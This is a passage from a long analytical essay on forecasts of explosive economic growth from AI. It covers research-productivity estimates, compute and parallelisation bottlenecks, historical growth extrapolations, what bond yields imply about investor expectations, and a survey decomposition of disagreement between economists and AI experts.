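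The figure for AI alone is higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so training a model of given ability takes a third of the compute a year later. Staff numbers and the compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1, which is on the border.

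The paper also lists other estimates of algorithmic progress. The table shows what the same formula gives for each one, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Technology | Yearly improvement | Implied λ/(1 − φ) |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | Not applicable | 0.32 |
| AI algorithms, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| AI algorithms, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| AI algorithms, estimate Cunningham and colleagues use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
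| AI algorithms, all stages of development | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These estimates cover different stages of model development and different periods, so they can't all measure the same thing. Still, published work is consistent with the fourth premise being either clearly true or clearly false, even in AI, where the data are best.

A ratio of 0.32 for the whole economy seems to settle the matter against explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that it doesn't, because an economy of AI workers also accumulates capital. Their condition for accelerating growth is

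$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} + \beta > 1$$

where β is the combined weight in production of everything that investment can add to.

Suppose output rises by 10% and stays at the higher level. With a constant investment rate, capital eventually rises by 10% too, and at a ratio of 0.32 technology rises by 3.2%. Today investment can add machines but not people, and β is about 0.3. The second round therefore raises output by 6.2% (3% from capital and 3.2% from technology). The third raises it by 3.8%, and later increases shrink toward zero. If AI workers replaced people entirely, β would be 1. The second round would then raise output by 13.2% and the third by 17.4%, and each later increase would be larger than the last.

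The break-even β is 0.68, so land, minerals and other inputs that nobody can make more of could account for up to 32% of production without stopping the acceleration. This is a strong result because it relies only on the ordinary, fairly pessimistic estimate of research productivity. But it assumes that those inputs keep the same share of costs as the other inputs multiply. If they were weak links, their share would rise and β would fall.

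Some economists object that institutions such as property rights and courts explain growth better than the number of researchers does. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a reason to be less confident that scaling up the workforce would be enough for explosive growth.

### Limits on adding researchers

The idea production function lets progress go as fast as anyone likes, provided that R is large enough. Two objections dispute this.

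AI systems doing research need computers both to run on and for their experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers may spend their time waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates the limit on software progress if compute and researchers are moderately hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of about 0.8. Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as today.

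At that pace, a year of progress would take twelve days, so the ceiling would hardly be noticeable at first. But with the same formula and an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling is only about 1.35 times today's pace. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers and compute substitute for each other in AI laboratories, but Cunningham and colleagues describe their findings as inconclusive. Benjamin Jones has argued that people can be the bottleneck too, because adding compute to research becomes less valuable when the number of human researchers doesn't keep up.

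The second objection is that research takes time and coordination, however many researchers there are. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. Even a huge number of extra engineers couldn't make the factory twice as productive in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements several times over. AI experiments have the same problem because many calculations must wait for earlier ones to finish. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

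Trammell therefore adds a second quantity, the technology for working in parallel, which limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. Useful research effort is the smaller of this limit and the number of researchers. For example, if the number of AI researchers doubles every six months but the limit doubles every two years, then after four years there are 256 times as many researchers but useful work for only 4 times as many.

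He describes three possible outcomes. If methods of working in parallel improve as fast as the research workforce grows, growth explodes as usually predicted. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate.

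No one has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when adding more agents stops helping. He expects AI teams to be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share their records directly. But copies share the same biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a few dissimilar people.

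### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

Researchers can already measure a narrower version of the fourth premise, because AI companies use AI to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to produce what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if outside inputs such as staff and training compute don't grow.

In one model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI raises research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms further. The loop sustains itself if the product of the three effects is greater than 1. The model uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, to measure capabilities.

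Two of the three effects have rough estimates. A 1% increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by about 1%, the borderline ratio from the table above. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Opus 4.7.

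The third effect is the hardest to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively found any benefit from AI in engineering. By April 2026, staff at Anthropic said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold, so the loop amplifies progress but doesn't keep itself going. A 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 0.6%, then about 0.35%, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4%.

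The true figure could well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research. In a 2026 survey by METR, which ran the trial of experienced developers, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, and the other inputs stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The result depends mostly on which measure of algorithmic progress is right.

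The link is also getting stronger. An average since early 2025 hides recent gains, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But this growth is also evidence against acceleration, because it means research effort has been growing faster than the calculation assumes, so a given rate of progress implies a lower return on that effort.

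In July, two of the authors wrote for METR (2026) that the calibration in an earlier version of the paper was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI researchers.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The economy reaches a singularity within six years. This result is compatible with the 9% in the other 2026 paper, which Basil Halperin also co-wrote, because the simulation starts from full automation of software research, while the 9% describes AI that helps human researchers.

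Davidson and colleagues also include a loop in which higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration and expect it to work more slowly. The simulation can't be tested until companies automate most of their software research, so its six-year figure describes only the model.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI might not spread to the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that raise output. Computers can quickly check whether a piece of code runs faster, so AI can practise on such problems almost without limit, but much of the economy's work can't be checked so quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow skills are more likely than broad skills to accelerate in the near term, though a breakthrough in how AI learns could spread from narrow skills to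 broad ones.

Some gains also have a built-in limit. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them. Training becomes twice as efficient, but that process can then offer no further gains. Progress driven by AI may therefore come in spurts.

### How likely the proponents think it is

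Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and a preference for goods made by people. They find none decisive. Regulation could hold growth back, but governments would probably have to keep cooperating as the cost of training AI falls.

Proponents of explosive growth have one main complaint, which is that critics rarely quantify the limits they cite. Output must have a physical limit, but a distant limit would still allow years of explosive growth. The same is true of the limits that weak links impose.

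Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at no more than about 50%. According to their summary of Davidson's report, he tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The gap between these estimates is larger than it looks, because Erdil and Besiroglu's figure also allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives. Their probability of explosive growth if it does arrive must therefore be above 50%.

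They warn against placing much confidence in their own figure, partly because it comes from applying growth models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. All the modern data used to fit those models come from economies in which people did the research and growth stayed far below 30%.

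## Which past each group extrapolates from

No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year for a decade, so anyone estimating the probability of such growth has to decide which past events it most resembles. Forecasters call these events a reference class. A family budgeting for a new roof would get very different estimates from its own past repairs and from what the neighbours paid for their roofs, even if it made no mistakes in the arithmetic.

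Forecasts of growth under AI draw mainly on the steady growth of rich countries since about 1870, on the much longer history in which growth sped up, or on the recent rise in computing power and AI test scores.

### What each past predicts for 2050

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, cars and computers. At that rate, Americans in 2050 would be 1.6 times as rich as in 2026. Leading growth economists surveyed, including Angus Deaton and Robert Gordon, overwhelmingly expect a similar rate for the world, about 2% a year over the coming century, according to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, which covers a Stanford seminar of October 2025. Most put the 90% range between 1% and 4%.

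Over the longer history, growth has sped up. World output took centuries to double before the Industrial Revolution and now doubles every 20 to 25 years, as the host notes in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. One simple way to extend this pattern is to assume that the growth rate doubles every time output doubles. Growth would then rise from 3% today to 11% in 2050, and output would become infinite in about 2059. If the growth rate doubles only each time output quadruples, growth in 2050 would be under 5%.

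The computing trend can't be extended to GDP directly, because chips and test scores aren't measured in dollars. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra supplied a link by estimating how many calculations the human brain performs and projecting when computers could match it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish report in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that her median date for transformative AI was 2050, and that she moved it to 2040 two years later. They define transformative AI that stays under human control as technology that pushes world growth above 30% a year. The last row of the table combines her date with their growth rate.

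| Past | Rule for the future | Output in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 2% a year | 1.6 | 2% |
| Steady growth, economists' range | 1% to 4% a year | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1% to 4% |
| Long acceleration, slower version | Growth rate doubles when output quadruples | 2.4 | 4.7% |
| Long acceleration, faster version | Growth rate doubles when output doubles | 3.6 | 11% |
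| Computing trend | 3% a year until 2040, then 30% | 21 | 30% |

The slower version of the long acceleration gives less output in 2050 than the top of the economists' range. The computing trend gives far more than either, almost entirely because it assumes that matching the brain's calculations leads to 30% growth.

### Steady growth and the Industrial Revolution

Income per person can't always have grown at 2% a year. If it had done so for the four centuries before 1870, people in 1470 would have been about 2,750 times poorer than Americans were in 1870, too poor to survive. Economists who extend the steady trend therefore have to treat the Industrial Revolution as a one-time change and assume that nothing comparable is coming.

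Economists have good reasons to prefer recent data. The records are much better, and the trend barely changed during several inventions that people at the time considered revolutionary. But a forecaster in 1750 who applied the same method to the previous 150 years would have missed the faster growth that followed. The economists described at the seminar acknowledged that ignoring earlier centuries makes a forecast more uncertain, but a range of 1% to 4% for a whole century allows for little of that added uncertainty.

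The steady trend may not last even without AI. At the return to research that Erdil and Besiroglu use, productivity would grow only about 0.3% a year if the number of researchers grew 1% a year, in line with population. It has grown faster because countries have moved a growing share of their people into research, which can't go on indefinitely. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, also notes Charles Jones's point that growth models assume a constant or growing population, which may turn out to be wrong. AI might therefore be what keeps growth at 2%.

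### The long acceleration and the slowdown since 1970

World output grew by nearly 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s but has grown by closer to 3% a year since about 1970. Anyone who had extrapolated the faster version of the acceleration in 1970 would have predicted infinite output by 1990. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and the curve became infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade.

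Besiroglu answers that research-based growth models predict the slowdown as well as the acceleration, because the feedback from output to population broke when birth rates fell. This is a good explanation, but it makes the long history much less useful as a forecast. Growth accelerates again only if AI can do what a growing population used to do, so this forecast can't be more certain than the prediction that AI will replace workers. The fit is also loose. Besiroglu says that growth of about 3% in rich economies is of the same order as their population growth, but their populations grow by 1% or less.

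The early data are weak too. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of early output depend largely on estimates of population. Many of those come from a 1970s atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Besiroglu says nobody has done much better since. He agreed with an interviewer's joking suggestion that the figures trace back to someone's guess.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of past growth. Besiroglu calls it an open question whether the Industrial Revolution continued a smooth acceleration or began a separate era of growth. The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of separate eras, though David Roodman, who prefers a smooth curve, found that part of Hanson's result came from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Extending a smooth curve gives a date for the next speed-up. If growth came in separate eras, the only precedents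 are the farming and industrial revolutions, and two cases are too few to predict when a third will come.

Even the modern data provide less evidence than they appear to. Besiroglu and his co-authors calculated that the US estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find effectively rests on three data points, because the productivity figures move so closely with everything else.

### Test scores and measured output

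AI systems have improved very quickly on tests, with little visible effect on national output so far. The podcast host raised this with Besiroglu, noting that some people had confidently predicted GPT-4 would show up in productivity statistics. Besiroglu replied that the systems were very new, and that human brains still do most of the computation that matters to the economy. Both points were reasonable, but he could have used them to explain away almost any result.

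Test scores themselves can also be misleading. According to Rinehart, the best-known estimate put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam for aspiring lawyers, but the comparison group included people retaking the exam. Against first-time candidates, GPT-4 scored in the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. In a randomised trial, law students who used GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

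The computing trend can't continue to 2050 in its present form either. Besiroglu says that production of data-centre chips has at least doubled every year recently, and 24 more years of that would multiply it by 17 million. Spending would reach its limit much sooner, because US spending on AI infrastructure is 1.4% of GDP and six more doublings would take it to 90% of today's GDP.

AI capabilities, however, have progressed faster than AI researchers expected. In a survey of 352 researchers published in 2018, the median forecast for when AI would outperform humans at all tasks was 2061. It was about 2059 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in the later survey of 2,778 researchers. So far, people who follow the computing trend have better predicted what AI can do, while those who follow the steady growth trend have better predicted economic output.

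### Professional habits

Economists prefer simple models that they can fit to observed data. Speakers at the Stanford seminar, where Besiroglu appeared with Erik Brynjolfsson, gave this as one reason economists treat full automation as speculation. Another was that they usually study what happens when an existing technology gets cheaper and spreads, which can lead them to overlook entirely new kinds of technology.

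Matt Clancy makes a good argument for this caution. Ten years of growth at 20% a year would equal about 90 years of growth at the usual 2%. Every model contains simplifications that do no harm under ordinary conditions, and he argues that they become less trustworthy the further the model is applied beyond those conditions.

AI forecasters more often start from what a future system could do and estimate its effect on the economy. At the seminar, Besiroglu repeated the comparison of chips and brains from his paper with Erdil, this time with a $50,000 chip, and concluded that the economy's capacity could double every year. The calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain, which doesn't exist, so nobody can check it against data. The same approach can lead to extraordinary forecasts, such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 40% chance that by 2040 someone will have built a Dyson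 sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star.

Besiroglu thinks economists have too strong an "immune system" against claims of technological revolution, because they have so often been right to reject them. He wants them to defer to AI researchers on what AI will be able to do. In a survey by Korinek and colleagues, the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, though the answers depended on the question's wording.

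He also suggested that the best way to convince economists might be to build GPT-5 and let them see it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the median economist in the 2026 survey still forecast growth of 2.5%.

Economists don't all agree, however. In a 2023 poll of European economists that Chow and colleagues cite, 64% said AI would raise global growth to 4–6% over the next decade, although many added that they expected a smaller increase.

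The split is older than ChatGPT. The World Economic Forum's *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth* described it in early 2018, shortly after an AI program had taught itself chess. Most economic forecasters had dismissed the advance, while many scientists, especially young ones, believed that basic knowledge was growing as fast as ever. The article noted that neither group has a great record of long-term predictions.

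### Self-selection and financial interests

People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and economists who consider the idea absurd rarely study it. Agreement within either group is weaker evidence than it looks, since people joined partly because of views they already held.

Financial interests are clearest on the AI side. Besiroglu worked at a research institute when he gave the podcast interview, and by the time of the seminar he ran Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Most AI company staff own shares or options whose value depends on what investors expect from AI. But the belief may also come first, since people who expect a boom have good reason to join such a company.

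Economists have financial interests too, but these don't all push them in the same direction. In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman 2026), Bernstein says AI is probably a bubble and that he has sold some of his investments in the sector. Furman keeps his savings in a global stock fund, so he would gain from an AI boom.

Most economists probably care more about reputation than money. Wrongly forecasting 30% growth would embarrass them, but missing a boom would do little harm to their reputation if almost all their colleagues missed it too. Besiroglu agrees that this discourages economists from working on the question, and adds that economists generally dislike making quantitative predictions.

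A financial interest in AI doesn't seem to affect growth forecasts in a simple way, since the few AI company staff in the 2026 survey gave the same median forecast as everyone else. The much higher forecasts come from heads of AI companies and from individuals speaking in public.

The setting may affect forecasts as much as the incentive does. In the podcast, Besiroglu put the chance of very high growth this century at close to 80%, while his paper with Erdil put the chance of explosive growth at no more than about 50%. He also said in the podcast that the chance was about three-quarters if AI can replace most workers. That could be lower than his overall figure only if such growth were likely even without such AI, so his spoken numbers are best read as rough impressions.

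### What interest rates say about investors' expectations

Bond investors lose money when they misjudge the future, whatever their profession. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore proposed using real interest rates, or interest rates after inflation, to find out what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be ten times richer in fifteen years have little reason to save now, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have none. In either case lenders become scarce, and borrowers have to pay more. In its simplest form, the relationship is

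$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3% without any risk of extinction. If growth were 30%, it would be 31%.

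Investors who are unsure would raise rates by much less. Suppose they think growth might jump from 2% to 30% in five years' time. The table shows the effect on a ten-year bond, using the same values.

| Chance investors give to the jump | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

Low real interest rates are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but investors could still give it about a one in ten chance. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

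Real rates have risen a lot since then. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds has averaged 1.9% since 2023, up from 0.4% in the years after the financial crisis, according to Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding To Inflation Pressure*. It reached 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

The ordinary ten-year yield rose from under 4% in late February to a peak of 5.36% on 7 October, according to Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026), and was 5.09% in early December. The gap between the ordinary and inflation-protected yields, a rough measure of expected inflation, is about 2.2 points. That is almost the same as its average since 2023, so the ordinary yield's rise above its own average for that period is in the real rate.

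Even if AI explained the whole rise of one percentage point above the average since 2023, which is a generous assumption, it would mean that investors expect either growth about one point higher each year or about a one-in-eight chance that growth jumps to 30% within five years.

Higher interest rates aren't necessarily a sign that investors expect faster growth. Bloomberg cites other explanations, including the war on Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, stubborn inflation, uncertainty about the Federal Reserve, government deficits and borrowing to pay for AI. *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026) reports that US companies outside finance with good credit ratings issued about $940 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, 33% more than a year earlier. Borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if the data centres never earn a profit.

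Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that a fall in housing investment has, for now, offset the pressure data centres put on interest rates. In a February poll of economists cited in Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), nearly 60% expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, which neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

A more basic objection is that growth and real rates may not move together. In September 2026 Stephen Miran, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, argued that high real rates reflect rapid growth to come. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) questions this, citing a 2016 study by James Hamilton and colleagues that found a weak historical link between growth and real rates.

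Chow and colleagues do find a link in data on inflation-protected bonds from the US, UK, Australia and Canada, and in survey data from 89 countries. But the US has sold such bonds only since the late 1990s. Their US data run through 2022, so they include only four 20-year periods, which overlap almost entirely.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth comes in different kinds, and the kind could well matter. For example, if AI's main benefit were a treatment for ageing that went on sale in 2040, people might save more now to afford it.

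The best way to isolate AI's effect on interest rates is to see how they move when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US bond yields around 30 model releases by four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

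On the standard theory, this means each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, less likely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the pattern a puzzle, since rates should rise if investors expect AI progress to speed up growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi, another study found that yields rise around releases of models that anyone can download.

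Yields could also fall for reasons compatible with faster growth. If most of the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save a large share of their income, they will buy more safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, discuss another explanation, that good AI news makes government debt safer because a larger economy would bring in more tax. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right.

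Corporate investment suggests much higher expectations. Wachter and Wachter (2026) note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and may spend twice that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi read this result as implying high expected GDP growth, but with great uncertainty.

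## Whether the disagreement is about AI or about the economy

Two people can forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities and disagree about how those would affect the economy. If they disagree about capabilities, the dispute should shrink over the next few years as both see how good the systems become. If they disagree about the economy, both could watch AI outperform people at most jobs, and one could still forecast 3% growth while the other forecasts 15%.

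Tom Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, writes that the disagreement between the two sides is "about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks different expectations about the pace of AI progress matter more than different views on AI's present impact, the speed of adoption, or how well AI's services replace human ones. Karger and colleagues tested this with their 2026 survey and concluded instead that the economists who answered disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

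### The case that the two sides expect different AI

Most academic estimates assume AI roughly as capable as it is today. In October 2025, Cunningham knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that allowed for AI able to do all human work, Korinek and Suh's and GATE, and both showed enormous growth. In GATE, world output is ten times as large by 2034, when automation is complete. This suggests that economists who assume very capable AI forecast very large growth. Jones and Tonetti's model has since weakened that argument, because growth in its past-automation run stays modest even as machines take over more tasks.

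*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains the gap much as Cunningham does, by saying that AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, while most economists don't. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, also traces its dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor largely to disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

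Cunningham also calculates that half a percentage point of extra growth a year for twenty years makes output only about 10% larger than it would otherwise be (1.005^20 = 1.105). He finds it hard to believe that human-level AI would add so little, so he infers that people who forecast half a point don't expect human-level AI.

However, Cunningham also observes that Metaculus forecasters expect rapid progress in AI but expect economic variables to stay fairly flat. He suggests that the forecasters may be unsure how fast AI will improve, or that the average may combine people with different beliefs. A survey can address both possibilities by telling the same people what AI progress to assume and then asking them about the economy.

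### The same arithmetic for very capable AI

Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. Robots do housework and the most dexterous factory jobs. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

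If it happened, the median economist would expect growth of about 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. Output in 2050 would then be $54.7 trillion, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the economists' unconditional forecast, which already includes some gains from AI. Output would be about 40% larger than in the slow scenario, in which economists expect growth of 2%.

These economists imagined AI that beats people at most work and still forecast a gain of 25% to 40% over 25 years. Cunningham may think they are wrong, but he can't infer from a low growth forecast that the forecaster expects weak AI.

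The economists' forecasts are hard to explain with weak links alone. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, output could rise 2.7-fold if half of all tasks became free and the displaced workers moved to other tasks. The economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 under rapid progress, down from 62% now, so they assume that most displaced workers find other work. Slow adoption must therefore be much of the reason they expect a small gain, and it was the reason economists gave most often.

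### How to separate the two kinds of disagreement

Suppose that two forecasters, Anna and Ben, each predict growth with rapid AI progress and without it.

Two forecasters can expect different economic growth because they disagree about AI. For example, Anna and Ben might both expect growth of 8% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, but Anna gives rapid progress a 50% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Weighted by these probabilities, Anna's forecast is 5% and Ben's is 2.6%.

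In another case, Anna and Ben disagree about the economy. Both give rapid AI progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it. If it happens, Anna expects 10% growth and Ben expects 4%. Their average forecasts are 4.4% and 2.6%, so anyone who saw only the averages could hardly tell the two cases apart.

To tell them apart, we can choose Anna or Ben at random, draw a scenario using that person's probabilities, and then draw a growth rate from the range that person thinks plausible in that scenario. If we repeat this many times, we can measure the spread of the growth rates by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This variance divides exactly into four parts.

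When Anna and Ben disagree about AI, their probabilities of rapid progress are each 20 points from the average of 30%, and growth differs by 6 points between the scenarios. Disagreement over which scenario will occur therefore contributes (0.2 × 6)², or 1.44, to the variance. When they disagree about the economy, their growth forecasts for rapid progress are each 3 points from the average of 7%, and that scenario has a 30% probability. Disagreement within a scenario then contributes 0.3 × 3², or 2.7. The rest of the variance comes from each person's own uncertainty. In the table, Anna and Ben are each unsure of growth within a scenario by about one point. The last column gives the result for economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030.

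| Share of variance from | Anna and Ben disagree about AI | Anna and Ben disagree about the economy | Surveyed economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over which scenario will occur | 17% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement over growth within a scenario | 0% | 30% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 71% | 59% | 4.9% |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 12% | 11% | 78.7% |

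The economists seem to disagree about the economy, as Anna and Ben do. But more than four fifths of the variance in their forecasts comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast rather than from disagreement between them.

### Why the scenario matters so little

Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The 0.3% figure is tiny because they think the scenario would make little difference to growth. The published variances imply that the average growth rate they expect is only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, compared with six points in the example.

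The formula squares the difference in growth between scenarios, so the result is sensitive to it. If economists on average expected rapid progress to add about seven percentage points to growth instead of one, the same spread in the probabilities they assign to the scenarios would produce as much variance as their disagreement within scenarios. The decomposition therefore largely reflects a belief shared by most economists in the survey, that very capable AI would add about a point to growth. As Karger and colleagues say, this is a belief about the economy, but it is also one that AI company heads reject.

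Another survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, used the same scenarios with a different group of experts in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey, but the median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both. The matching forecasts may not show that beliefs about AI have no effect on growth forecasts. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten points should raise expected growth by 0.1 points, which would be hard to see in a median.

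### Other groups

The result for economists might not apply to people who work on AI. The researchers ran the same calculation for everyone else, and the table gives the shares of variance that come from disagreement.

| Group | Within a scenario, 2030 | Over which scenario, 2030 | Within a scenario, 2050 | Over which scenario, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 16.1% | 0.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
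| AI experts | 14.3% | 0.5% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 10.8% | 0.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% |
| General public | 17.5% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 0.3% |

In every group, people disagree more about the economic effects of a given AI scenario than about which scenario will occur. For 2050, AI experts disagree with each other about the economic effects more than economists do. The difference is larger still for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios makes up 62% of the variance among AI experts and 40% among economists. When the two groups are pooled, so that any difference between them is included, disagreement within scenarios makes up 15.5% of the variance in forecasts of growth to 2030, and disagreement about which scenario will occur makes up 0.4%.

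### What the calculation could miss

**The calculation uses only two scenarios.** Respondents gave a full range of outcomes only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast. The researchers inferred the rest, treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Any disagreement over slow versus moderate progress therefore counts as disagreement about the economy. Economists disagree widely on this, and the middle half gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. But they expect growth of 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so shifting 30 percentage points of probability from one to the other changes expected growth by less than 0.2 points. A third scenario would probably have raised the 0.3% to between 1% and 2%, still far below 16%.

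The researchers removed respondents whose inferred range for slow or moderate progress had a negative variance, which is impossible. For growth to 2030, this excluded 7% of economists and 22% of AI experts, according to the paper's appendix, although its main text gives higher figures for economists. The problem arises when someone gives rapid progress a high probability but keeps a narrow overall range. This may have excluded a larger share of the people who expect rapid progress, which would make disagreement about AI look smaller.

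**The dates don't match well.** The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, while the growth forecasts labelled 2030 cover 2025 to 2029. Someone who expects a boom after such AI arrives would have no reason to forecast it for those years. The forecasts for the late 2040s avoid this problem but have another, because the scenarios don't describe AI in the twenty years after 2030. Two people could agree on the rapid scenario but disagree about whether AI keeps improving afterwards, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy.

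Some of the apparent disagreement about the economy may be disagreement about AI, because respondents may have pictured different AI when reading the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios combine cognitive skills with robotics, and that one respondent may have imagined AI that only just qualifies as rapid while another imagined far more advanced AI. They think the effect was limited, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

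In a weak-links economy, where the least productive tasks limit total output, robots may determine whether growth explodes. An economist who left robots out without saying so was forecasting the effects of a much weaker AI than the scenario describes. If many economists did this, their 3.5% growth forecast is too low for the scenario as written.

The researchers capped growth forecasts at 10% a year when they pooled the answers, so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate. This is sensible for a survey of ordinary expectations, but it means a forecast of 30% counts the same as one of 10%. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s under rapid progress, so the pooled results leave out some of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers.

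### Whether both can be right

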